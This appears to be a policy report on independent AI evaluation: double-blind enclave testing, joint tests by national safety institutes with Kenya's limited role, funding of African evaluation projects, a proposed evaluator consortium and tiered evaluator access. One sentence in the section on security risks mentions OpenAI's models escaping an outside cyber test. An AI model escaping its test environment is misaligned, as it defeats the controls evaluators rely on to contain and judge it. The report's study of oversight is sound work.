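In a pilot published in August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the double-blind method will be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A government could, for instance, use secret questions about biological weapons without showing them to the developer.

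An earlier trial of PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, showed only that the software could work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic ran a biology test in an enclave in under two hours. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined has multi-year support from Coefficient Giving.

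The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, but AVERI still had to trust Google, because some of Google's code was too difficult to convert into a form AVERI could check and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. The model was also about a year old and small enough to fit on one graphics processor, whereas the largest models would need a cluster of protected machines.

Trask and colleagues report that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed, and they consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles. A small evaluator may therefore struggle to use the method until somebody standardises the contracts and software. The public also learned nothing from the pilot about how safe the model was. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI gave its findings to Google confidentially and that nobody published a score.

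### Evaluators outside the United States and Britain

National institutes have tried to share the work by testing models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines three exercises their international network ran between November 2024 and July 2025, and finds no later published exercise. Ten institutes took part, but not all of them ran models.

In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, and Kenya judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. Kenya had a larger role in the third, which tested AI agents. Its staff brought local concerns into the tests by writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the leading institutes, Singapore's and Britain's, ran the main tests, and Kenya's tasks used a scoring system designed elsewhere.

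Kenya's income does not fully explain this division of work. Canada is a rich country, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises either. It translated and analysed material in Cantonese and Farsi. Australia ran tests in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU ran some in the third. Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles, but the published records don't show whether they did.

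The choice affects the quality of the results, whoever made it. Automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could recognise a wrong score in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring software, and India had no institute in the network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

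The study also describes 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa. The table shows how five African-led ones got their computing.

| Project | Computing and funding | What could limit further work |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Hewlett Foundation grant | The end of the grant |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa | Free Microsoft cloud credits | Renewal of the credits |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa | University hardware and paid cloud services, with no outside funding | Reliance on volunteers |
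| AfroBench, pan-African | Credits from two providers | Renewal of the credits |
| IrokoBench, pan-African | Credits from five short-term sources | Separate applications to each source |

These African projects differ from METR's work. Sunbird tested speech recognition, for example, and Lelapa tested a language model it had built itself. None of the five reported access to an unreleased version of a closed model. AfroBench covered 64 African languages, but it adapted many of its tasks from English, so some low scores may reflect a poor fit between the task and the language.

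Computing was not always expensive. Sunbird's study of how much training data it needed used about 20 hours on advanced graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at $5 an hour. A study led from Barcelona ran on a single consumer graphics card, using ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. African doctors received credit for collecting the images, but African institutions did not design the study or analyse the results. Donors could therefore do more by paying for permanent research staff than by providing large amounts of computing.

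All 12 projects relied on temporary resources. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing resources of its own. Singapore is much better equipped, with its own testing platform and a record of leading joint exercises. None of the ten institutes is in Latin America, and no Latin American organisation appears to have published an evaluation based on special access to a frontier model.

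### An international consortium

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed bringing evaluators and developers into one organisation. They listed only six outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks, including Apollo Research and METR's parent organisation. They thought evaluators working with the leading developers were focusing on extreme risks and neglecting other large-scale harms.

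The consortium would decide which evaluations were most urgent and assign them to suitable members. It would also help members share knowledge and coordinate their response when a test revealed a serious risk. Having a consortium could also save a lot of negotiation. If seven developers each made separate agreements with 30 evaluators, they would need 210 agreements. If each developer and evaluator signed one with the consortium instead, 37 would be enough. A new evaluator in Kenya or Brazil could join once, without persuading each company separately.

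But developers would also be members of the consortium, and they might use their position to keep out critical evaluators or steer the work towards easier questions. If the consortium assigned all the work, it could also spread its leading members' mistakes across the field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended workshops, further research and fundraising before anyone set up the consortium, which does not appear to exist yet. The AI Evaluator Forum now publishes shared standards, but it does not assign evaluations or guarantee access.

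### Would more evaluators make testing less safe?

There are good security reasons to keep the number of evaluators small. If each evaluator with access to a secret model had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 10% with five evaluators and about 64% with 50. Even experienced organisations have accidents, as the theft of METR's credits and the escape of OpenAI's models from an outside cyber test showed.

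More evaluators also mean more work for the developer. If each evaluator needed 40 hours of the developer's staff time before a launch, 50 evaluators would need 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. Some evaluators would probably run poor tests. A false alarm could distract people from investigating a real danger, and a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe.

These objections are much stronger for unreleased models than for public ones. A researcher who tests a public chatbot has no secret model to leak and needs little help from the developer. Others can repeat a doubtful test, although a misleading result may spread before they do. Developers could therefore let many people test public models and reserve more sensitive access for fewer evaluators.

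The EU's code contains a simple version of this idea. Companies that sign it promise to give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable public version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security rules can differ for each type of access. The code's exception for models as safe as an earlier one also applies. The table outlines a fuller system, with illustrative numbers and requirements.

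| What evaluators could test | How many could take part | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | Anyone who follows the rules | Good faith and responsible reporting of flaws |
| Public models' written reasoning | Dozens | A published evaluation that others have repeated |
| Versions without safeguards | Ten to 20 | Relevant expertise and strong security |
| Unreleased models and internal systems | A few for each type of risk | Careful earlier work with versions without safeguards |

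Tiers would answer most of the objection for public models. They would limit but not remove the risk for secret models, and having fewer evaluators would mean fewer chances to notice a problem before release. Most new evaluators would also start with tests that come too late to affect the launch.

The biggest difficulty would be moving up to higher levels of access. A new evaluator cannot show that it handles secret models safely until somebody lets it use one. It could first work under an experienced evaluator, or test a model in a secure enclave without receiving a copy. Accreditation could confirm that its security was good enough. But if developers set the criteria and made every decision, they could keep critics at the lowest level.

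The code requires companies to publish their selection criteria, but the passage on access sets no deadline for decisions and gives no right of appeal. An outside panel could make the decisions, explain each refusal and tell the applicant what to improve. It should also reserve some places for evaluators who speak rare languages or have local knowledge, and help them pay for security. Otherwise Kenya's institute could meet every technical requirement it can afford and still depend on Singapore or Britain to run its tests.
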